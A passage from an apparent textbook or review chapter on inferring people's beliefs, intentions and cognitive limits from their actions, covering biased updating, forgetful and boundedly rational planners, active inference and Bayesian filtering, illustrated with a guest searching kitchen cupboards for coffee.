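Ignorance is not an error in reasoning, so a guest who has seen nothing is right to give each cupboard a probability of 0.5. Opening a cupboard removes her ignorance. It also corrects a false belief, unless she began by giving the truth a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. A forgetful guest may have to open the cupboard again.

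*Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (Papadamos, 2023) formalises three of the many forms of biased updating: confirmation bias, framing bias and anchoring bias. Papadamos notes that anchoring, in which an agent bases its decision on one recent piece of information and may ignore the rest, can be justified when time or memory is short.

Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, shows how people who can process only limited information have a reason to ignore weak evidence, and how doing so can create a lasting bias. Suppose Ruth wonders whether the kitchen has mice. If it has, she will hear scratching on 20% of nights, and if it hasn't, on 10%. Scratching therefore doubles the odds that there are mice, while a quiet night lowers them by only a ninth. Over 50 nights she hears scratching on five, the number expected in a house without mice. If she starts from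 even odds and updates on every night, her probability of mice falls to 0.14. If she ignores the quiet nights because each is weak evidence, it rises to 0.97. In Compte's model, only agents who understand how they have filtered their evidence avoid this error.

### A cautious guest and two cues

To see how a bias looks to an observer, suppose Ruth starts by giving each cupboard a probability of 0.5. Two friends tell her that the coffee is on the left. Each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

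Now suppose that Ruth gives each report half its proper weight. In terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, she updates by

new log-odds = old log-odds + ½ · log(0.8 / 0.2)

Halving the logarithm of 4 gives the logarithm of 2, so each report only doubles the odds. After both reports the odds are 4 to 1, so she gives the left-hand cupboard a probability of 0.80.

Ruth's action depends on the difference in value between the two cupboards, which is 0.88 for an exact updater and 0.60 for her. With β = 3, an exact updater would open the left-hand cupboard 93% of the time, and Ruth does so 86% of the time. An observer who assumes that she updates exactly can still explain the 86% by concluding that β is about 2, but he would be mistaking her scepticism for carelessness.

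His mistake has consequences as soon as the situation changes:

| What Ruth knows | Her belief in the left-hand cupboard | How often she opens it | What the observer predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both friends said left | 0.80 | 86% | 86% |
| Only one friend spoke, and said left | 0.67 | 73% | 77% |
| She can see the coffee on the left | 1 | 95% | 88% |

The last row shows how to estimate β separately from the underweighting of evidence. When Ruth can see the coffee, underweighting the evidence doesn't change her belief, because conclusive evidence is still conclusive at half weight. Her remaining slips therefore depend only on β. The observer would need on the order of a hundred such choices to reliably detect a difference of seven percentage points.

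If the host could ask Ruth for her probabilities, he could measure her bias directly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) sets out a method for doing this with people who are learning how often an AI system is right. The method compares each change in a person's stated belief with the change that Bayes' rule would produce, and estimates the ratio σ. A σ of 1 means exact updating, a lower value means conservatism and a higher value means overreaction. The value depends on how the modeller represents the bias. If the host compared Ruth with an ideal agent who heard the same reports, he would get a ratio of 0.56 for the first report (a rise of 0.17 instead of 0.30) and 0.94 for the second (0.13 instead of 0.14). Her bias is the same both times, but this measure makes it look almost absent by the second report.

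Treating a bias as noise also does worse in practice. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey, describes a comparison in which models that included systematic errors performed significantly better than models that treated people as rational apart from softmax noise.

### Ignorant and inconsistent agents

An observer with the wrong account of someone's errors can also misjudge what that person wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats her smoking as a nearly optimal choice could predict it well and still be wrong about what she values.

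"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" describes an agent by five features: her prior belief about the world, her utilities, how steeply she discounts the future, how noisy her choices are, and her type. The type concerns time inconsistency, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them. The agent multiplies the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means she is more impatient. With k = 1 and a step of one day, she takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30 she switches to the $100, because she can now have it immediately.

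A "naive" agent does not expect its preferences to change as it nears a temptation, and a "sophisticated" one does. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café. The route passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in when she gets close. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. Alice updates her beliefs about restaurants correctly but has a false belief about herself. In a dynamic Bayesian network, that false belief would enter through the values in her policy, because she calculates the value of each move using wrong predictions of her later moves.

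The observer puts a prior over all five features and calculates which combinations would probably have produced the route. If he assumes that Alice's knowledge of the restaurants is accurate, he concludes from her route that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnut shop, because she set out for the café, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. If a noodle shop near Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her route is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

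Evans and colleagues compared the model with people in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate knowledge and had seen her choose the café twice before. They judged that Alice's route was best explained by giving in to temptation and Beth's by avoiding it. In the second, people had neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The three leading explanations for each route were the same for the model and the participants, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency. Temptation accounts for the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, so the model assigns it a lower probability.

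In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because one long detour suggested that she was avoiding temptation. Of the participants, 54% (±7 points) also said she preferred the café. An even split lies within that margin, so the result is weak evidence that people share the model's conclusion, but it does count against the idea that they simply infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most often.

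### Forgetful agents

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models agents with imperfect memory, whereas Evans and colleagues' agents remember everything they have seen. At each step, a memory process corrupts the agent's record of its past observations and actions, and a parameter θ sets the severity. The agent applies Bayes' rule to the corrupted record and then chooses actions with a softmax policy suited to its θ.

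Forgetting changes the structure of the network. If Ruth can lose an old observation, her belief may change when nothing new has happened. She has to work it out again from everything she still remembers, because her previous belief is no longer enough to update from. The modeller can restore the Markov assumption by adding a variable for her memory, which depends on her previous memory and the latest observation and action, and making her belief depend on that variable.

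The task takes place in a small T-shaped maze. The agent starts in a corridor and sees only the squares next to it. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent earns a reward by going to whichever end at the top shows the same object. The reward shrinks as the agent takes longer. At every step, the agent forgets each sighting of the object with probability θ. The probability that a sighting survives three steps is about 0.22 with θ = 0.4 and about 0.03 with θ = 0.7.

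Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of eleven values of θ:

| θ | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Take one step down, see the object and go straight to the matching end |
| 0.4 | Stay near the object to collect several sightings |
| 0.7 | Go back and check again after forgetting |
| 1 | Skip the room and guess |

The observer has to infer both θ and what the agent currently remembers. An exact calculation must consider every possible damaged record, and the number of these grows with each step. Zhu and colleagues approximate it with a nested particle filter. The outer layer holds candidate values of θ, and each candidate has an inner set of possible memories. After each action, the filter updates every possible memory, works out the belief it would produce and calculates how likely the agent's action would be under that belief. It then gives more weight to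 the memories and values of θ that made the action likely. The policies are already trained, so the filter does not have to solve the maze again for every candidate.

In simulations covering all eleven values, the average error in θ after 100 steps was 0.0087, with a standard error of 0.0035. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and by 95% after 78. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because agents with those values behave similarly. In the extended version of *More Than Irrational* (2025), Zhu and colleagues vary the randomness of the agent's choices. The filter still found θ in all but the noisiest setting, where it was slower and ended with a larger error.

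They also trained a simulated assistant that knew where the reward was. It could do nothing, remind the agent of something it had seen, or tell it what to do, which carried a higher penalty than a reminder. The assistant rarely interrupted agents with a θ of 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders and instructions to those between 0.4 and 0.8, and relied more on instructions from 0.9 upwards, since those agents would forget a reminder at once. The simulated agents always believed a reminder and followed instructions whenever they were unsure enough, so the experiment does not show how people would react to such help.

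Zhu and colleagues obtained these numbers under favourable conditions. They simulated the agents with the same model that the filter used, and gave the filter the layout of the maze, the form of the memory process, what the agent saw and its goal. The small error shows that the actions contain enough information to recover θ when the model and these inputs are correct. The study had no human participants, and Zhu and colleagues think their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. They also take the agent's goal as known and infer only its limits and beliefs, whereas Evans and colleagues infer what the agent wants along with its biases.

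### Are these agents rational within their limits?

Zhu and colleagues argue that much apparently irrational behaviour is the best an agent can do with the memory it has. Limited memory explains more than softmax noise can. An agent with a perfect memory and a low β would also make wrong turns, but it would have no particular tendency to return to the room just after forgetting what was there. The two accounts also predict different responses to help. If someone pinned a picture of the object at the top of the maze, a forgetful agent would no longer have a reason to go back, whereas a noisy one would keep making wrong turns.

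The agent's rationality is unusual, however, because its policy is adapted to its forgetfulness, as if it knew how bad its memory was, but it forms its beliefs by treating the damaged record as accurate and complete. In Evans and colleagues' terms, it is sophisticated in its actions but naive in its beliefs. A person who overrated her memory would be naive in both, and would not stay for a second look.

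A more serious difficulty arises if the modeller may choose any limits he likes. Suppose Ruth looks for coffee ten times in a morning, opening either the left-hand or the right-hand cupboard each time, in no apparent order. Each choice would be the best one under some belief, and some lapse of memory would produce that belief. The host can say that she opened the left-hand cupboard because she had forgotten finding it empty, and the right-hand one because she had just remembered. If he picks a suitable lapse after each action, with β = 3, he can give the whole sequence a probability of about 0.6. He could have done the same for any of the other 1,023 sequences, so he learns nothing about Ruth from the fit.

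Stating the lapses in advance removes the illusion. If he thinks that before each action she is equally likely to be sure of the left or sure of the right, every sequence gets a probability of 1 in 1,024, the same as if she had tossed a coin. A model that allows every sequence has to divide its probability among all of them. For the same reason, Evans and colleagues' observer gives little credit to explanations that work only for a narrow range of utilities.

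Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by severely restricting the limits. A single number, θ, describes the agent's memory. It stays constant and affects only sightings of one object. An agent that wandered off after a good look, or that visited the room despite remembering nothing, would be improbable at every value of θ.

Economists restrict the limits an observer can attribute to an agent in another way, by assigning a cost to information. In models of rational inattention, learning about the state is costly for the agent, and the observer infers this cost together with her rewards. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a way to test for bounded rationality from choices alone. The test is informative because the same cost must account for all her choices. If Ruth checks the label carefully when a guest has an allergy and hardly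 glances at it otherwise, one cost of attention can explain both. If she is careless about the allergy and meticulous about the biscuits, the host could keep the theory only by assigning her a different cost for each, which would again mean choosing her limits after seeing what she did.

The corresponding test of the memory model for a person would be to estimate θ in one task and use the same value to predict what she does in another.

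## From belief and intention to action

In the coffee example, Ruth had only two cupboards to choose from, so the host could work out the action table on paper. For longer tasks, he needs a general way to fill in P(a | b, i), the probability of each action given her belief and intention. This table makes the modelled agent goal-directed, because her intention can affect the world only by making some actions more likely than others.

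### Counts and stored plans

The simplest method is to count. If the host had records of Ruth's belief, intention and action on many mornings, he could use the observed frequencies as his table. Han and Pereira's Linux records suit this method because each user had a set task. Ordinary records show only actions. In *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (2011, first appeared in 2002), Bui, Venkatesh and West suggest using expectation–maximisation for such records. This procedure uses a provisional table to estimate the hidden values, recounts with those estimates to get a better table, and repeats.

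Counting works only if the future resembles the records. Pairing each of 66 possible beliefs about three cupboards with each of two possible drinks already gives the table 132 rows, and Ruth may never have been in many of the situations they describe. If the host installs a fourth cupboard, the old counts don't cover it. The counts also record only what she does under an intention labelled "coffee", not how opening a cupboard helps her get coffee.

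A plan library needs less data. The modeller lists the plans an agent might follow and the steps in each, and the next action depends on the plan and how far the agent has got. Bui and colleagues trace the approach to Kautz and Allen, whose 1986 system could list the plans that fitted someone's actions but could not rank them by probability. The approach assumes that the modeller has thought of every plan, including what the agent does when a step goes wrong.

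Most probabilistic versions also leave out the state of the world. Suppose Ruth opens the left-hand cupboard and then the right-hand one. Without a record of what the first one contained, the observer cannot tell whether her plan failed and she is trying again, or it succeeded and she has started something else.

### Policies that choose other policies

The abstract hidden Markov model of Bui and colleagues replaces fixed plans with a hierarchy of policies. A policy at the lowest level has four parts: the states in which it applies, the probability of each action in each state, the states in which it may stop, and the probability of stopping in each. A higher-level policy has the same parts but selects lower-level policies instead of actions.

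The first example is a building with eight rooms, two wings and four exits. Each room has four policies, one for leaving by each of its four doors. Each wing has three policies, one for leaving by each of its exits, which work by selecting room policies. At the top level, four policies represent leaving the building by the north, south, east or west exit.

The dynamic Bayesian network has two variables for each level at each time step, one for the current policy and one for whether it has just ended. A policy continues until it ends, and its replacement then depends on the policy above it and the current state. A policy can end only when the one below it has ended, so a person cannot finish leaving the wing while she is still crossing a room.

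This structure gives intentions more plausible durations than a fixed chance of changing at each step would. A policy for leaving a room lasts until the person is outside. The structure also explains why a person's position alone does not predict their next move, since two people in the same doorway may be heading for different exits.

The model has no rewards and does not assume that the agent acts well, so it can represent inefficient behaviour as easily as efficient behaviour. But someone has to supply the probabilities at every level. Bui and colleagues chose them by hand for the simulated building and left learning them from data to future work.

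They also applied the model to video from six cameras covering a corridor, a laboratory and two offices. When one man stopped near a computer, the system at first gave equal probability to his using it and to his walking past, then settled on his using it as he stayed there. Its estimate of which exit he would eventually take hardly changed while he was in the laboratory, because the modellers had defined only one middle-level policy for that room and his actions there could give no evidence about his exit. These examples show that the system could run in real time, but they do not measure how often it was right.

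To keep the calculation manageable, the program samples possible positions and the times at which policies end, then calculates the probabilities of the policies exactly. In the simulated building, this was as accurate as sampling every variable and took about an eighth of the computing time. With the camera data, it took about a fifth.

The hierarchy allows only one top-level policy at a time, so it cannot represent someone who switches between making coffee and laying the table. It also makes each choice depend on the current state, which assumes the agent can see that state or at least ignores anything she saw earlier. To use the hierarchy in the five-variable network, a modeller could make the choice depend on the agent's belief instead.

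### Values from full planning

The most expensive method is to calculate how good each action is, taking into account everything the agent might do afterwards, and put the results into the softmax policy. For a POMDP with a limited number of moves, the value of an action is

Q(b, i, a) = r(b, i, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) · maxₐ′ Q(b′, i, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward Ruth expects, minus any cost, and b′ is her belief after taking action a and observing o. The second term is the value of her best next move, averaged over what she might observe. This value is zero after the last move.

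Suppose Ruth thinks the coffee is equally likely to be in either cupboard and has time to open only one. Finding it is worth 1. She can also ask the host first, but the interruption subtracts 0.1. If only the next move counts, each cupboard is worth 0.5 and asking is worth −0.1, so with β = 3 she asks about 8% of the time. If the following move also counts, asking is worth 0.9, because it lets her open the right cupboard, and she asks about 62% of the time.

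Unlike a stored plan, these values adapt when the cupboards or Ruth's beliefs change. But the calculation grows very quickly. With three actions and two possible observations after each, there are about 60 million sequences of ten moves. The observer also has to repeat the calculation for every intention he considers.

The softmax policy assumes that the agent knows the value of every option and makes mistakes only when choosing between them. It also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, given her belief and intention. These assumptions are reasonable for someone who occasionally opens the wrong cupboard, but not for someone who has failed to think ahead.

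### Searching a little, then acting

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent who plans part of the way to a goal, acts, and then plans again. At each time step, the agent does the following:

1. If its current plan covers the present step and state, it takes the planned action and does no further planning.
2. If the plan has run out, or the agent is in a state the plan did not anticipate, it draws a random search budget. The budget is the number of states it may examine.
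3. It searches forward from its present state, usually examining the most promising states first.
4. When it reaches the goal or uses up the budget, it adds the path to the last state it selected to its plan and starts following it.

The search is a randomised version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. For each state s, the agent adds the cost c(s) of getting there to a rough estimate h(s, g) of the remaining distance to goal g. It then chooses which state to examine next with probability

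P(s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s, g)] / γ)

where a larger γ makes the search more random. The budget follows a negative binomial distribution, which makes both very short and very long searches unlikely. With the settings in most of the experiments, the average budget was 38 states.

In a dynamic Bayesian network, this agent needs another variable, its plan, between intention and action. Each plan depends on the previous one, so a single poor search can affect many later actions, whereas a softmax policy adds randomness to each action separately.

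Suppose the coffee is in a locked pantry ten steps down the hall, and the key hangs in the kitchen. Ruth walks to the pantry, turns round and comes back for the key. A softmax agent who knew about the lock would have fetched the key first, so each step down the hall counts as a separate mistake. If each has a probability of 0.08, as in the earlier coffee example, the probability of all ten is about 1 in 90 billion. The host could make the walk more plausible by lowering β. But if Ruth's movements are that random, her return to the kitchen might be random too, and he can infer little from it about what she wants.

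For an agent with a limited search budget, a single search that stopped before it reached the lock can produce the whole detour. If such a search happens one time in five, the ten steps together have a probability of about 0.2. Ruth's return for the key then shows that she has made a new plan and is strong evidence that she wants something from the pantry.

### Backtracking and failure in the experiments

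Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the model on four tasks. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger across a grid. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent in a maze tries to reach one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Intrusion Detection has about 10³⁰ states and 20 possible goals, each a set of attacks on up to ten computer servers.

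They compared the planner with a softmax model in which the agent knows the state and the observer calculates its values in advance. For three of the tasks, the calculation failed to converge or was too slow to be practical. They therefore added an "oracle" version, which was given the states that the test routes would visit and focused its calculation on them. An observer could not use this version in practice, because the route isn't known in advance, but it shows how the softmax model performs when computing time is less of a problem.

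In one maze, the agent picks up a key and unlocks a door, which suggests that it wants the yellow gem. It then goes back for a second key, which it needs only for the blue gem. The planning model switches its prediction to blue as soon as the agent turns back. The oracle softmax still gives yellow a high probability, because it treats undoing earlier moves as a fairly likely kind of noise.

In another maze, the agent heads for the blue gem and uses its only key on the first door, when it should have collected two more keys first. It can no longer reach any gem. The planning model allows for this mistake because its estimate of distance ignores doors, so moving closer to the gem looks like progress. The softmax model wrongly favours the red gem, and its probabilities stop changing once the key is gone because every action is then equally useless for every goal.

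Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a method in which a plan's probability falls exponentially with the number of steps it adds to the shortest route. The method was often accurate but took up to 30 times as long as their planner. It assumes that the agent can still reach every goal, so after the failure in the second maze it gave all three gems equal probability.

Eight people watched ten routes, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the planning model and 0.51 with the oracle softmax. With so few people, this is only preliminary evidence, but the difference is large.

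The results for accuracy are less one-sided. These figures show how often each model ranked the true goal first, three-quarters of the way through a route:

| Task | Limited planner | Softmax | Softmax with oracle | Average seconds per step, planner and ordinary softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67% | 92% | 86% | 2.55 and 0.16 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.86 and 154 |
| Block Words | 91% | 56% | 96% | 4.15 and 63.6 |
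| Intrusion Detection | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28 and 1,069 |

The ordinary softmax performed no better than guessing on Doors, Keys & Gems and Intrusion Detection, but it was the most accurate model on Taxi, which has only 125 states. The oracle version beat the planner on every task at this stage. Much of the planner's advantage over the ordinary softmax therefore comes from avoiding a calculation that the softmax could not finish. With less evidence, a quarter of the way through, the planner beat the oracle on every task except Intrusion Detection.

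These tests favoured the planner in one respect, because its own planning model, with the same settings, generated the inefficient routes. When five people supplied the routes instead, the planner ranked the true goal first 79% of the time on Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% on Block Words. It can therefore recognise goals from human behaviour without an exact model of how people plan.

The agent in these experiments always sees the state, so the model has no belief variable. To model a guest who doesn't know where the coffee is, we would have to start the search from her belief and include actions that provide information. That would bring back some of the computation that POMDP planning requires, although the budget would still limit how far she searched.

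### Wrong goals, poor plans and slips

A wrong move can result from an accident as well as from a poor plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who leaves home without her keys. If she turns back after one step, she may have taken that step by accident, but if she gets as far as the bus stop, she more likely failed to plan.

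The extended version of the limited planner includes three sources of error. At each step, the agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear". Its limited search may produce a poor plan. It may also take a random action instead of the one it planned. Because the original goal stays fixed while the temporary goal can change, the observer can infer the original goal even when the agent is pursuing the wrong one.

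In the first experiment, people watched 16 routes through Doors, Keys & Gems and judged which gem the agent wanted. In the second, they watched an agent stack blocks and judged which word it was spelling. After exclusions, the first had 18 participants and the second had 27. The full model's correlation with their average judgements was 0.87 (±0.04) for the gems and 0.86 (±0.02) for the words. The gem version of the model left out goal mistakes because its goals were too simple for the agent to confuse.

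Alanqary and colleagues then removed one source of error at a time and fitted each reduced model to the judgements again:

| Part removed | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Goal mistakes | not in the model | much poorer fit when the agent misspelled a word |
| Limited planning | slightly better fit for slips, much poorer fit for bad plans | poorer fit overall |
| Slips in action | much poorer fit when the agent slipped | poorest fit for every kind of mistake |

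The softmax model failed in different ways in the two tasks. When the agent spelled "paer", the model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there than "pear". However, it matched people's judgements well when the agent had made a bad plan for stacking blocks, because such mistakes took only one or two moves to undo and could be treated as random slips. It did much worse in the maze, where bad plans led to longer detours or permanent failure. A modeller who expects only brief mistakes may therefore not need to represent planning separately.

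The full model has more adjustable settings than its rivals, which could have helped it fit the data, so Alanqary and colleagues compared the models across many settings. The full model still did better in nearly all cases. The experiments show that observers allow for people's mistakes when they infer a goal, but not how often people make each kind of mistake, because the researchers designed the routes to contain them.

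Observers can notice a mistake without being able to identify it. When asked afterwards, participants noticed that something had gone wrong in 81% of the faulty maze routes and 70% of the faulty word-building sequences. In the word task, they correctly identified slips in action only 20% of the time.

### Working backwards from an intended end

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, start from the state the agent intends to reach, whereas the limited planner searches forward from the agent's current state. Active inference is a theory in which perception and action both serve to reduce surprise, which is how improbable observations are under the agent's model of the world. To choose an action u, the agent calculates the action's expected free energy, G(u), which in its simplest form has two parts, risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how far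 the observations the agent predicts differ from those it prefers, and ambiguity measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state.

An agent that uses only G shows what Friston and colleagues call "sentient" behaviour, by which they mean that it chooses actions for their predicted sensory consequences. They call behaviour "intentional" if the agent also has an intended end state, which adds a cost H(u):

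P(u) ∝ exp(−G(u) − H(u))

To find H, the agent lists the states from which it could reach the end state in one move, then in two, and so on until the list includes its present state. An action gets a high cost if it leads to a state from which the agent could not reach the end state in the moves remaining.

In the pantry example, the end state is having the coffee. Ruth needs 13 moves: take the key, walk ten steps, unlock the door and pick up the tin. Her first move must leave her in a state from which 12 more are enough, as taking the key does. If she steps into the hall without it, she has to go back and needs 14 more, so that action gets a high penalty. The method only checks whether one state can lead to another, which takes much less computation than calculating a value for every sequence of actions.

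Friston and colleagues tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which an agent moves four balls between three towers to match a target arrangement. Both agents calculated G for only one move ahead. The one with preferred observations but no intended end state solved only problems that needed four moves or fewer, while the one with an intended end state solved all 100, including some that needed eight moves or more. In a simple version of the video game Pong, an agent without intended states managed rallies of at most four hits on the harder setting, while one that intended to hit the ball played fluently after about three simulated minutes.

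The method requires precise knowledge of the goal and of how actions change the world. Friston and colleagues conclude that a baby could not act intentionally by their definition, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states. The definition therefore excludes much of what people ordinarily call intentional. The method also does not account for the short-sighted mistakes that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out to explain, since an agent who knows the whole route back from the goal would never forget the key.

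### Can reinforcement learning explain intentional behaviour?

Friston and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act so as to gain reward, can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. They start from an earlier experiment in which neurons grown in a dish learned to play Pong. Nobody knows what such neurons find rewarding, so the experimenters could not reward them and instead sent unpredictable signals after each miss. In the simulations, too, the agent learned to hit the ball without reward.

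These results show that an agent can learn Pong without an explicit reward, but they don't rule out a reward-based explanation of the same behaviour. A reinforcement learner that found predictable signals rewarding might also learn to avoid misses, and the paper does not test such a learner.

The claim is more plausible for model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the value of each action in each state without predicting what will follow. Friston and colleagues mostly use this version to represent reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that agents in model-based versions simulate possible futures before choosing, but object that these versions define goals through rewards instead of intended states.

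In a puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi, that difference need not affect behaviour. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches the target. The value of each arrangement is then minus the number of moves still needed, and the best action is always one that reduces the moves needed by one. Working backwards from the target selects the same actions. Friston and colleagues trace their method to dynamic programming, which is also a standard way to calculate values from rewards.

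Their comparison on this puzzle does not separate intended states from rewards either. The successful agent could use information about the whole route, while the other looked only one move ahead, so the result shows the benefit of looking further ahead. To support the broader claim, they would need to compare their agent with a model-based reinforcement learner that had the same knowledge and could look equally far ahead.

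A better argument against the model-free version is that the agent has to learn again when its goal changes. If Ruth has learned only which movements usually get her coffee, she can't immediately plan how to get tea, as she could if she knew how the kitchen works. This flexibility depends on having a model of the world, which an agent can have whether its goal is a reward or an intended state.

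## Inferring beliefs and intentions from observed actions

The action table gives the probability of each move for a known belief and intention. Ruth's host usually sees only the move and wants to infer the belief and intention behind it. Inverse planning evaluates every candidate belief and intention in the table and gives more weight to those that made her behaviour likely. Baker and colleagues compare this with vision, in which the brain infers a scene from the image it produced. Many scenes can produce the same image, just as many states of mind can produce the same action, so both inferences depend partly on what the observer thought likely beforehand.

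### The filtering procedure

The host can revise his view of Ruth after every move:

1. List the combinations of belief and intention that she might have, and give each a weight equal to its prior probability.
2. When she acts, multiply each weight by the probability of that action under that combination.
3. For each combination, work out what she would have seen as a result of the action, and update the belief in it accordingly.
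4. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to one.
5. Return to step 2 when she acts again.

If combination k contains belief bₖ and intention iₖ, its new weight after action a is

wₖ · P(a | bₖ, iₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ · P(a | bⱼ, iⱼ)

Step 3 changes Ruth's probabilities under each explanation of her behaviour, and steps 2 and 4 change the host's.

If the host does not know the state of the kitchen, each combination also has to include a state, because what Ruth sees depends on it. He then also multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of his own observations under that combination. For example, if he sees the coffee, the weight of every combination that puts it somewhere else drops to zero.

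### Two moves in the kitchen

Suppose that the coffee is on the left and the tea on the right, and that the host knows this. Ruth may want either drink, and she may expect to find it in either cupboard. That makes four combinations, each with a prior of 0.25. She opens the left-hand cupboard:

| Ruth wants | She expects it on the | Prior | Chance she opens left | Product | Product ÷ 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
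| coffee | left | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.23 | 0.46 |
| coffee | right | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02 | 0.04 |
| tea | left | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.23 | 0.46 |
| tea | right | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02 | 0.04 |

The probability that she wants tea is still 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.50. The host has learned that she probably expects her drink to be on the left, but not which drink she wants. The two most probable explanations are that she wants coffee and is right about where it is, or that she wants tea and is wrong about where it is.

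Ruth now sees the coffee. Under all four combinations, she becomes certain that the coffee is on the left and the tea on the right. The host's weights stay the same, because he already knew what was in the cupboard. Ruth then turns to the right-hand cupboard. This move had a probability of 0.95 if she wanted tea and 0.05 if she wanted coffee, since she would then have turned away from the coffee by mistake.

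| Ruth wants | She first expected it on the | Weight so far | Chance she turns right | Product | Product ÷ 0.500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | left | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.46 × 0.05 = 0.023 | 0.046 |
| coffee | right | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.004 |
| tea | left | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.46 × 0.95 = 0.437 | 0.874 |
| tea | right | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038 | 0.076 |

The probability that Ruth wants tea is now 0.874 + 0.076 = 0.95, and the probability that she wanted tea and wrongly expected it on the left is 0.87. After her second move, the host also revises his estimate of a belief she no longer holds. He raises the probability that she first thought the tea was on the left from 0.50 to 0.874 + 0.004, or about 0.88.

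This result depends on step 3. If the host forgot to update Ruth's beliefs after she saw the coffee, he would think that if she had expected her drink on the left, she still did. Her turn to the right would then have a probability of 0.08 under the two leading explanations and 0.92 under the other two. The products would all be about 0.037, so each combination would return to its initial probability of 0.25.

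An observer comparing just two explanations doesn't need to normalise their probabilities. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* multiplies the ratio of their probabilities from the earlier steps by the ratio for the latest step. In the kitchen example, the two leading explanations were equally probable after the first move, and the second move multiplies their ratio by 0.95/0.05. A mistaken search for tea is therefore 19 times as probable as a successful search for coffee followed by a slip.

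So far Ruth's intention has stayed the same. If it can change, the host needs an extra step before each new action, in which every combination passes some of its weight to combinations with the same belief and a different intention:

w′(b, i′) = Σᵢ P(i′ | i, b) · w(b, i)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ruth changes her mind after looking into the first cupboard. The probability that she now wants tea remains 0.95, but the probability that she wanted tea all along and looked in the wrong place falls to 0.46 × 0.9 × 0.95 / 0.5, or 0.79. A new explanation, that she came for coffee, found it and then decided on tea, has probability 0.46 × 0.1 × 0.95 / 0.5, or 0.09.

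### When to list and when to sample

The host can calculate exact answers if his list is short and each combination leads to only one belief after each observation. Both conditions held in the maze experiments of Ying and colleagues, where the longest list had a few thousand entries. If Ruth sometimes overlooks what is in front of her, each look splits a combination into one version in which she noticed the tin and one in which she did not, so a single starting belief could have 1,024 versions after ten looks.

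In such cases the observer can draw a manageable number of combinations at random from the prior. For each combination, he also draws at random what the agent noticed, and then he weights the combinations as before. This method is called sequential Monte Carlo. Ying and colleagues point out that their procedure is a case of it that becomes exact when nothing in the environment is random and the list is complete.

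Sampling can miss the correct combination of beliefs and intentions. If that combination has a prior probability of one in a thousand, a thousand random draws will leave it out 37% of the time, and later evidence cannot add it. After a few informative actions, nearly all the weight may also fall on a handful of samples. The usual remedy is to copy the samples with large weights and discard those with small ones, but this cannot add a missing combination either.

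Often the length of the list matters less than the amount of computation needed to evaluate each action for every entry on it. The later program of Ying and colleagues calculates the shortest route to a goal from each possible state once, then stores and reuses the result. The value of a move for an uncertain agent is then the average of its values in the states she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each state is.

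This shortcut assumes that the agent's uncertainty will vanish after her next move. In the version of the kitchen example where Ruth has no idea where the coffee is, she can open only one cupboard, and asking the host first lowers her reward by 0.1. Asking is worth 0.9, while standing silently for a moment and then guessing is worth 0.5. The shortcut gives 0.9 for asking and 1 for standing silently, because it assumes that she will know where the coffee is by the time she chooses. The error probably did less harm in the mazes, where a player has to walk to a box anyway to get the key inside.

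### Judging goals from movement

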